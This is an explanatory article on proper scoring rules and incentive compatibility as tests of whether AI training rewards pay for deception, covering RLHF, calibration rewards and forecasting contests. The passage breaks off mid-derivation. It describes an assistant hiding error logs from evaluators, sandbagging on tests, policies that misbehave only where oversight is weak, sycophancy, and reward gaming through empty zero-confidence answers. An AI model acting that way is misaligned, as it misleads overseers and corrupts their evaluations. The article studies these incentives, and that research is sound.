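# Proper scoring rules and incentive compatibility as tests of whether a reward pays for deception

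## What does it mean for a reward to pay for deception?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster's stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Economists who study auctions, taxes and the funding of public works use a broader notion called incentive compatibility, which means that participants in a scheme do best by reporting their private information honestly. Both ideas grew out of the same problem. When one party wants to learn what another knows, the reward on offer may itself give the informed party a reason to distort the answer.

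Developers often train AI systems by rewarding their outputs, which makes the rewarded kind of output more frequent. The person or program that assigns the reward may know less about the subject than the system does. If the system can expect more reward for reporting something other than what it believes, the reward pays for deception, though this definition is loose and needs tightening. A designer can often check a reward for this flaw before training, because the answer depends on the reward, the evaluator and the system's beliefs.

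### The agent, the report and the evaluator

An agent observes something and forms a belief about a question. It then sends a report, which may be a probability, an answer, a text or a recommendation. An evaluator (a person, a model or a program) sees the report and some part of the truth, and sets the reward.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the gap between agent and evaluator with a weather reporter, an AI system that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check an answer about temperature against the reading. They have no reading for sunshine, so any reward they write for an answer about it can depend only on their guess about whether the sun shone. Sharing the agent's data does not always close the gap. In another of their examples, a drone streams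 its laser-ranging data to a human, who sees every point but cannot make out the objects that the drone's own system recognises.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing outputs. The training algorithm samples outputs from the policy, observes the reward for each, and adjusts the policy to make outputs with higher rewards more probable. People cannot grade every output of a long training run, so developers commonly collect a limited set of human judgements, often choices between two outputs, and fit a second model, called a reward model, to them. The reward model assigns each output a number, and the difference between the numbers for two outputs predicts how often a person would pick one over the other. Developers then train the policy using these numbers as rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

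A reward model trained on human evaluations also misses whatever the evaluators failed to see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that tries to install graphics drivers by typing commands and fails. In one run the error message appears in the log. In another the assistant has redirected the message to a place where nobody will read it. A human comparing the two logs may well prefer the clean one. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's view follows deterministically from what happened, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy whose runs look best given the evaluator's beliefs, which need not be the policy whose runs are best. The assistant in this example never writes a false sentence, but the log, which serves as its report, leads the evaluator to the wrong conclusion.

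### Honest, truthful and deceptive reports

A truthful report matches the facts, while an honest report matches the agent's belief. For questions with a single answer, Friedl and colleagues define a truthful answer as the actual value of the variable, and an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable given everything it has observed. When the report is itself a probability, the honest report is the agent's own probability.

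They illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. When they err and he follows them, his call is honest but untruthful. The same is true of a referee who overrules a correct signal because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes. An agent can also happen to say something true that it believes is false, which makes the report truthful but dishonest.

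The difference matters because developers usually cannot reliably tell what a system believes, so they cannot reward honesty directly. They can reward true statements when they know the truth, and that is often enough to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a referee earns a bonus for each correct call, as judged by an infallible video review after the match. He maximises his expected bonus by making the call he thinks is most likely correct, which is also the honest call.

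When the review is fallible, whether honesty is the best strategy depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the errors are noise that the person being reviewed cannot predict, honesty may still be best. If they follow a pattern he can learn, he may earn more by reporting what he expects the reviewers to conclude. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that routinely gives the answer the evaluator would judge correct.

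Deception requires more than a dishonest report. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) proposes a definition, which *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates as three conditions. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other comes to hold a false belief in the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. The definition treats belief and intention purely as matters of behaviour, so we can apply it without settling what goes on inside a machine. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to some other policy were that outcome certain anyway.

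Sahbane and colleagues apply it to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It earns 2 points for escaping attack and 1 more for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Its opponent wants to attack only weak signallers, and attacks any that retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the opponent takes it for strong and stays away. If the opponent were certain to stay away regardless, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 points, which shows that it defends to prevent the attack, so all three conditions hold.

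The claim that a reward pays for deception is weaker than this. It requires only that some departure from the honest report raises expected reward, whether or not anyone intends to deceive or is deceived. In the war game, that departure raises expected reward by 1 point. A departure can raise expected reward without fooling anyone. For example, an employer who knows that every applicant exaggerates by a tenth can correct for it and end up with accurate beliefs, but any single applicant who stopped exaggerating would still lose by it.

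### Incentive compatibility

The economic theory of such schemes is called mechanism design, and its founders won the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the field for the prize, reports that Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. He added the concept of incentive compatibility in 1972. A participant's type is their private information, including preferences that the designer cannot see, and a direct mechanism asks everyone to report their type.

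In its dominant-strategy form, incentive compatibility requires honest reporting to be each participant's best choice whatever the others do. The survey's example is Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves's mechanism for deciding whether to build a bridge. Everyone states what the bridge is worth to them, and the authorities build it if the total exceeds the cost. If it is built, each person pays the cost minus the total the others stated. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and the others have stated 70 between them. Someone who values it at 40 would pay 30 if it is built, and can't change that fee by stating a different value. Stating less than 30 would only stop a bridge that is worth more to them than they would pay. Someone who values it at 20 could get it built by exaggerating, but would then pay 30 for something worth 20 to them.

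The weaker equilibrium form, named after Bayesian Nash equilibrium, requires only that honest reporting be best in expectation, given the participant's beliefs about the others and provided the others report honestly too. This lets designers do more. For example, the Clarke-Groves fees generally don't add up to the cost of the bridge, but the fees in an equilibrium version by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet do. However, a participant's honesty then depends on their expectations about other people's honesty. The same dependence appears in schemes that score AI systems' answers against one another.

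When there is a single agent, and its reward depends on its report and on facts it cannot control, the two forms are equivalent. Incentive compatibility then means that the honest report maximises the agent's expected reward, whatever the agent believes. Proper scoring rules are the best-studied case. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, places them within information elicitation, the design of schemes that draw private information from agents who maximise their expected score.

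Writers on AI training also apply the term to the human raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, so the rules for collecting their judgements affect the data before anyone fits a reward model. Honest raters are useful, but their honesty doesn't determine the incentives of the system trained on their judgements.

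### The revelation principle, and what it leaves alone

The revelation principle, the best-known theorem of mechanism design, can make dishonesty look like a minor problem. It states that an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. The proof shows how to construct one. Suppose an evaluator halves every estimate of working hours before comparing it with the hours actually worked, and pays more the closer the two are. An agent that expects a job to take ten hours reports twenty. Under a new scheme, the agent's report is doubled before it reaches the same evaluator. An agent that expects ten hours now does best by reporting ten, because the evaluator then receives twenty, which was already the agent's best report. The payments and the outcome are the same as before.

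The original halving evaluator still rewards reports of twenty. The principle guarantees that an honest counterpart exists, but to build it the designer has to know which strategy the agents follow and commit to carrying it out for them. The counterpart also produces the same outcome as the original. If a flattering description used to win a poor piece of work a high mark, the new scheme gives the same high mark when the work is described honestly. Economists value the theorem because it lets them search for the best achievable outcome among honest schemes alone.

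The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that the revelation principle does not deal with multiple equilibria. A scheme may have one equilibrium in which everyone is honest and a worse one that the participants settle into instead. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) prove a revelation principle with the same limit for AI agents whose preferences and capabilities the designer does not know. In their model an agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake one, because it cannot pass a test beyond its ability. The agents also act after they report, so incentive compatibility must rule out double deviations, such as underperforming in an evaluation and then disobeying the instructions that result. They prove that the intended behaviour is one equilibrium and leave the stronger guarantee, which might also deter collusion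 between agents, to later work.

### Two gains

Incentive compatibility is a yes-or-no property, and few real rewards satisfy it exactly. Two quantities, "misreport gain" and "evaluator-modelling gain", give a finer measure. Neither has a settled name in the literature, and the working definitions used here combine standard concepts.

The misreport gain is the most expected reward that an agent can add by departing from its honest report. Write $R(r,\omega)$ for the reward that report $r$ earns when $\omega$ describes everything else the reward depends on, including the evaluator's verdict. Let $b$ be the agent's belief about $\omega$ and $h$ its honest report. Then

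$$\text{misreport gain} = \max_r \mathbb{E}_b[R(r,\omega)] - \mathbb{E}_b[R(h,\omega)].$$

The maximum includes the honest report, so the gain is never negative. If the gain is zero for every belief, a single-agent scheme is incentive compatible. If it never exceeds some small amount $\varepsilon$, the scheme is approximately incentive compatible. When several reports are equally honest, such as the same answer written as a paragraph or as a list, $h$ is the one with the highest expected reward. Expectations are calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that wrongly believes it can fool its grader has a positive misreport gain even if the attempt would fail.

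The evaluator-modelling gain is the expected reward that an agent adds by using information about its evaluator, beyond what it knows about the question. It applies a standard tool of decision analysis, the value of information, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, trace to Ronald Howard's work of 1966. They compare the highest expected utility an agent can attain when it sees a variable before deciding with the highest it can attain when it does not; if the first is larger, the variable has value of information. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) treats that value as a number, the difference in expected value between the two cases. Let $x$ be what the agent knows about the question and $e$ a piece of information about the evaluator, such as a taste or a blind spot. Then

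$$\text{evaluator-modelling gain} = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_r \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, e]\Big] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[R \mid x].$$

An agent can always ignore $e$, so this gain is never negative either. The gain is zero if the same report is best whatever $e$ turns out to be. A grader's answer key is information about both the grader and the question, so $x$ must already contain anything $e$ would reveal about the question.

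A grader's taste in layout shows how the two gains differ. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the grader's favourite layout earns another 0.2, and the agent knows the correct answer. Half of all graders prefer numbered lists and half prefer paragraphs. An agent that does not know its grader's preference expects 1.1 points. One that learns the preference gets 1.2, so the evaluator-modelling gain is 0.1. The misreport gain is zero, because the agent reports the answer it believes in either case.

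An agent can also gain from lying without gaining from knowing which program is evaluating it. Suppose a program gives 1 point for each test an agent claims its code has passed, and never runs the tests. An agent whose code passed seven of ten tests gains 3 points by claiming all ten. If every program it might face gives points this way, finding out which one is running would not change its best report, so the evaluator-modelling gain is zero.

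In a third case, learning about the evaluator gives an agent a reason to misreport that it did not have before. The agent is certain that a piece of code has a flaw. With probability 0.6 its report goes to a careful reviewer who will find the flaw, and with probability 0.4 to a hasty one who will miss it. The reward is 1 if the report agrees with the reviewer's verdict.

| Report | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer | Reviewer unknown |
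|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" (honest) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Correct" | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

An agent that cannot tell the reviewers apart does best by being honest, so its misreport gain is zero. If it can tell them apart, it earns 1 point every time, which makes its evaluator-modelling gain 0.4, and its misreport gain is 1 point whenever it faces the hasty reviewer. The reward rule is the same in both cases, so a test of incentive compatibility has to specify what the agent knows about its evaluator. A reward that passes the test with one system may fail it with a better-informed successor.

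### Optimal behaviour and trained behaviour

Both gains concern which reports a reward makes optimal. Training may not produce those reports, partly because reward reinforces a system's past outputs and need not become something the system pursues. Friedl and colleagues point to a related difference between mechanism design and training. An auction designer takes the bidders' preferences as given and sets up the auction so that honesty serves those preferences. Developers shape the system's preferences, and they want it to keep answering honestly after deployment, when honest answers no longer earn a reward.

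Their main theorem shows that the two questions can have different answers. If an evaluator would make mistakes only in situations that training never covered, the evaluation simulator receives the same reward in training as an honest agent. A training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may then produce the simulator, even though no misreport would have increased its reward in training.

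A system may come to exploit a positive gain from misreporting without ever calculating it. Bergemann and colleagues describe two routes to misreports that look strategic. In the first, a model understands that it is being evaluated and foresees how its report will affect its later treatment. In the second, selection produces the same pattern without that understanding. If developers retrain or remove the policies they catch misbehaving, the remaining policies will tend to be those that misbehave only where oversight is weak.

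## Which scoring rules reward honesty when the truth comes out?

A reward is easiest to test when the evaluator eventually learns the truth, as when a forecaster states a probability of rain and the next day's weather settles the question. Write $S(r,1)$ for the score that report $r$ earns if the event happens, and $S(r,0)$ for its score if the event does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ then expects

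$$\bar{S}(r;p) = p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

In these terms, a rule is proper if reporting $r=p$ gives the highest expected score for every belief $p$, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. A rule that awards 1 point for any report is proper but not strictly proper, so it gives forecasters no reason to lie or to be honest. Both definitions assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, is not risk-averse, and cannot influence the event.

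### Three rules and a belief of 0.7

Let $a$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier rule, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorology journal in 1950, gives a report $r$ the score $-(r-a)^2$. The logarithmic rule gives the natural logarithm of the reported probability of the actual outcome, and the linear rule gives that probability itself. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 can expect the following scores.

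| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | -0.21 | -0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | -0.25 | -0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | -0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules are strictly proper. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $r$ has an expected score of $-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2$. The first term reflects the uncertainty of the weather, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the expected loss from misreporting, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief.

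Under the linear rule, the expected score is $(1-p)+(2p-1)r$, a straight line in $r$. The line slopes upwards when the belief $p$ is above one half, so the best report is 1.0. The forecaster in the table gains 0.12 by claiming certainty instead of reporting honestly. The gain is largest, at 0.125, for a belief of 0.75.

A reward close to the linear rule has appeared in AI training. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) focuses on a reward that falls with the absolute distance between a model's stated confidence and its probability of being correct, and lists a version for single samples. When confidence is compared with a single right-or-wrong mark, this reward amounts to the linear rule and encourages exaggeration. The same reward would favour a report close to the share of right answers over many attempts if confidence were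 compared with that share instead.

### Why proper rules come from convex functions

Checking a rule against every belief and every report would take forever, but a theorem makes this unnecessary. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, credit it to John McCarthy's work of 1956, and statisticians usually associate it with Leonard Savage and with a 2007 paper by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief $p$. A rule is proper exactly when $G$ is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and the score for each report $r$ comes from a straight line that touches the graph at $r$:

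$$S(r,a) = G(r) + G'(r)\,(a-r).$$

This is because, for a fixed report $r$, the expected score $p\,S(r,1)+(1-p)\,S(r,0)$ is a straight line in the belief $p$. A forecaster with belief $p$ does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at $p$. The highest points of a family of straight lines always form a convex curve. Under a proper rule, the line for report $p$ is highest at $p$, so each report's line touches the curve at that report and never rises above it.

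The converse also holds, so designers can make a proper rule from any convex curve by scoring each report according to the curve's tangent at that point. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, so no misreport can have a higher expected score than the honest report. If the curve has no straight stretches, every misreport has a strictly lower expected score.

For the Brier rule, $G(p)=-p(1-p)$, a convex curve with its minimum at one half. The tangent at the report 1.0 is the line $p-1$. At a belief of 0.7, the curve is at -0.21 and the tangent is at -0.30, matching the two values in the table. Under the linear rule, the lines for all reports cross at a belief of one half. At every other belief, the highest line is the one for a report of 0 or 1. The upper parts of these two lines form a V, and the line for an honest report of 0.7 lies below it.

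The shape of the curve also determines how much a forecaster gains by finding things out, and the Brier rule can give only a weak incentive to do so. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and could do research that would move the belief to 0.4 or 0.6. Under the Brier rule, with 1 point added to keep scores between 0 and 1, the research raises the expected score by only 0.01. Under a rule that gives 1 point if the outcome reported as likelier occurs, it raises the expected score by 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that when scores must stay within fixed limits, V-shaped curves like the one behind this second rule give the strongest incentive for such effort on a single quantity. However, the second rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score for a report of 0.6 as for a report of 1.0. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule fixes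 this.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models ask for an answer rather than a probability, and give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An agent whose best guess has probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never optimal, whatever the agent believes about which answers the grader will accept. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

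Right-or-wrong grading makes the most likely answer the best one to give, but the agent misreports its confidence by presenting a guess in the same form as something it knows. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main leaderboards still reward bluffing.

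They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An agent whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Several national exams have used penalties of this kind. Partial credit for abstaining works in the same way: if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, paying $t$ for "I don't know" sets the same threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

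The penalty was harder to use in training than the algebra suggests. In an earlier attempt, researchers varied the threshold from prompt to prompt, but the model's behaviour barely changed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half abstain. The rewards are -1 and 0 at a threshold of 0.5, where the penalty is 1, and -9 and 0 at a threshold of 0.9, where the penalty is 9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become -1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal at either threshold.

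He and colleagues dropped the division, which exposed a second problem. The penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, so questions with high thresholds can dominate training. Multiplying every reward by $1-t$ caps the penalty without changing the decision to answer or abstain, but it also weakens the signal, so they phased it in. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small model trained this way went from abstaining on about 19 per cent of questions to about 49 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but 81 per cent falls short of the 90 per cent target. The guarantee holds only for an agent whose beliefs about its own accuracy are right, so an overconfident agent can follow the rule honestly and still miss the target.

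### Scoring an answer and its confidence together

A single threshold shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below one number. An evaluator can learn the confidence itself by applying every threshold at once. At threshold $t$, the capped version of the reward gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. If an agent with stated confidence $r$ answers at every threshold below $r$, adding up its rewards over all thresholds and doubling the total gives $1-(1-r)^2$ for a right answer and $-r^2$ for a wrong one.

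Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models on exactly this reward, which they write as correctness minus Brier loss:

$$R = a-(r-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A forecaster's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 turn out to be right.

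Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't raise its expected reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though doing so avoids the Brier penalty. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

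The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. For comparison, they trained the same model on a plain right-or-wrong reward, and also fitted a separate classifier to predict when that second model was right.

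The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error on HotpotQA and on six datasets that the models had not trained on. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten groups by stated confidence, so zero is best.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
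|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR roughly halved the model's original calibration error, while training with the right-or-wrong reward increased it. The error remaining after RLCR, an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

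A second version, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, showed the same pattern less strongly. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, at almost equal accuracy (72.7 and 72.9 per cent). On five other datasets the errors were 0.25 and 0.49, and RLCR was slightly less accurate (50.9 per cent against 52.5).

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect on its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the reflection prompt to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the reflection from the RLCR model, its error rose only to 0.09.

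### Why the rule must be bounded

It might seem that any strictly proper rule could replace the Brier term, but the logarithmic rule fails. With honest confidence, the expected reward for correctness plus a logarithmic score is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence has an expected reward of 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of -0.19. The expression stays below zero until $p$ reaches about 0.65, so an agent whose best answer is less likely than that to be right does better by deliberately giving a wrong one. The agent honestly reports zero confidence in the wrong answer, but that answer is not the one it believes.

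Damani and colleagues give the general condition. Let a correct answer earn $\lambda$ points, and let $L(r,a)$ be the loss that the scoring rule subtracts. The likeliest answer is the best one if

$$L(p,1)-L(p,0)\le\lambda \quad\text{for every } p.$$

A small increase in the chance of being right earns the agent more of the $\lambda$ points on average, but it also makes the agent more likely to incur the loss for a right answer instead of the loss for a wrong one. When the agent's confidence $p$ is low, the loss for a right answer is larger because the agent expected to be wrong. Under the Brier rule, the difference between the two losses is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh it at every confidence level.

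A bounded scoring rule can still reward deliberate errors if the weights are wrong. If a developer doubled the Brier term and left the point for correctness alone, the expected reward for an honest answer would be $2p^2-p$, which is negative when the answer has less than an even chance of being correct. Deliberate errors would then score higher again. With no reward for correctness, they would score higher whenever the model was unsure of its answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, and it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

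Damani and colleagues also tested the logarithmic rule. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic rule, it chose the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier rule it made real predictions, of which 34.4 per cent were correct. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic rule did not collapse. It reached 59.5 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, slightly worse than with the Brier rule. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether the collapse occurs depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions may also have mattered, because they explicitly offered the invalid answer in the toy task but not on HotpotQA, where the model would have had to find that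 strategy without being told.

### Later attempts to train calibrated confidence

RLCR's results seem to depend a good deal on the model it starts from. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied it to mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. It had mostly moved its typical confidence closer to its average accuracy. A model can have a calibration error of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so a low error can hide an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder test, accuracy dropped by 39.1 per cent and mean confidence by only 9.7 per cent.

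Wang and colleagues blame the confidence values that models produce before this training begins. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5 per cent of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model outputs, and they prove that how strongly it pushes a model towards or away from any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already outputs that value. A model that almost never outputs 0.3 will therefore hardly learn when 0.3 is right. They propose supervised training beforehand on examples that cover the whole range of confidence, and report that it improved calibration across five reinforcement learning methods.

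*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure. Over 437 training steps with an RLCR-style reward, a 14-billion-parameter model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. These runs were only lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward and adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

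The Brier rule itself may be part of the difficulty. Its expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the distance from the honest report, so a model that says 0.9 when it should say 0.8 loses only 0.01 points on average. The honest report is still the unique best one, but nearby reports score almost as well, which gives training only a weak signal to separate them.

### Prizes for the top forecaster

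A proper rule can also stop rewarding honesty if the organisers of a contest convert scores into something else. Suppose two forecasters compete for one prize on a single question, and the better Brier score wins. Your rival has reported 0.7 and you believe 0.6. If you report 0.6, you win only if the event doesn't happen, which you think has probability 0.4. If you report 0.8, you win if it does happen, with probability 0.6. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but you want to beat your rival rather than get the best expected score.

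Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters can often improve their chance of winning such a prize by reporting extreme beliefs. Even if everyone is honest, a perfect forecaster may in extreme cases have no chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues propose a way of selecting the winner that keeps honesty optimal and becomes more likely to pick the most accurate forecaster as the number of events grows.

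Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions and a forecaster who knew the true distributions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46 per cent of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3 per cent of the time when distorting the reports on two questions. The incentive to distort reports shrinks as the number of questions grows. Organisers can also counter it by awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, but the incentive returns if the number of tickets rises too steeply with the score.

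Sempere and Lawsen found a larger distortion in a scoring formula that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open used at the time. The site multiplied a forecaster's Brier loss by the share of the question's lifetime during which they had a forecast in place, but it measured that lifetime only up to the moment the question was settled. Take an event that has a 10 per cent chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise will not happen, on a question that stays open for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the question's whole lifetime and count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who reports $r$ for those two weeks and 0 afterwards therefore expects a loss of

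$$0.1\,(1-r)^2 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,r^2,$$

which is lowest at about $r=0.74$. The best report is more than seven times the honest one. Measuring participation against the full planned year would make the rule proper again. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the matter during an earlier forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the other participants had voted against fixing it.

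## Why do pairwise human preferences fail to reward truthful answers?

A prize for the better of two forecasts can reward exaggeration, even when a proper scoring rule decides which one is better. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences rely on many contests of this kind, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, usually without knowing the truth. These comparisons can fail to reward honesty for two reasons. Raters pick the answer they believe, and they may be wrong. A pick also records which answer won but not by how much, so it can reward exaggeration even when raters know the truth.

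### From choices to rewards

Developers usually turn these choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $R(x,y)$, and that raters prefer $y$ to another answer $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent.

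To fit a reward model, developers adjust it to minimise the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged.

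Apart from its sign, this loss is the logarithmic scoring rule, applied to the reward model's forecast of the rater's choice. The rule is strictly proper, so if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, a flexible enough model with unlimited data ends up predicting exactly the share of raters who prefer each answer. Fitting therefore produces an accurate forecast of raters' opinions. The truth of an answer affects the loss only through those opinions. If a share $s$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, the fitted gap in reward is

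$$R(x,y)-R(x,y')=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

### When raters believe the wrong answer

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer "yes" to "no" as the answer to a question. The fitted gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ in favour of "yes". The calculation doesn't use the agent's belief, so an agent that is 95 per cent sure the answer is "no" has a misreport gain of 0.85. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 70 per cent more precisely.

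How often a trained policy gives the false answer depends on how strongly the developers optimise for reward. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known form of the best policy under this penalty. This policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta R}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. If the starting policy answers "no" 95 per cent of the time, the best policy still does so 89 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$, but only 22 per cent of the time at $\beta=5$.

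### When raters know the outcome

Now suppose that raters wait until the outcome is known and then pick the forecast closer to it. The agent reports $r$, and its rivals' forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the event happens, the agent wins whenever the rival's forecast is below $r$, which has probability $r$. If the event doesn't happen, the agent wins whenever the rival's forecast is above $r$, which has probability $1-r$. An agent that believes the probability of the event is $p$ therefore expects to win with probability

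$$pr+(1-p)(1-r).$$

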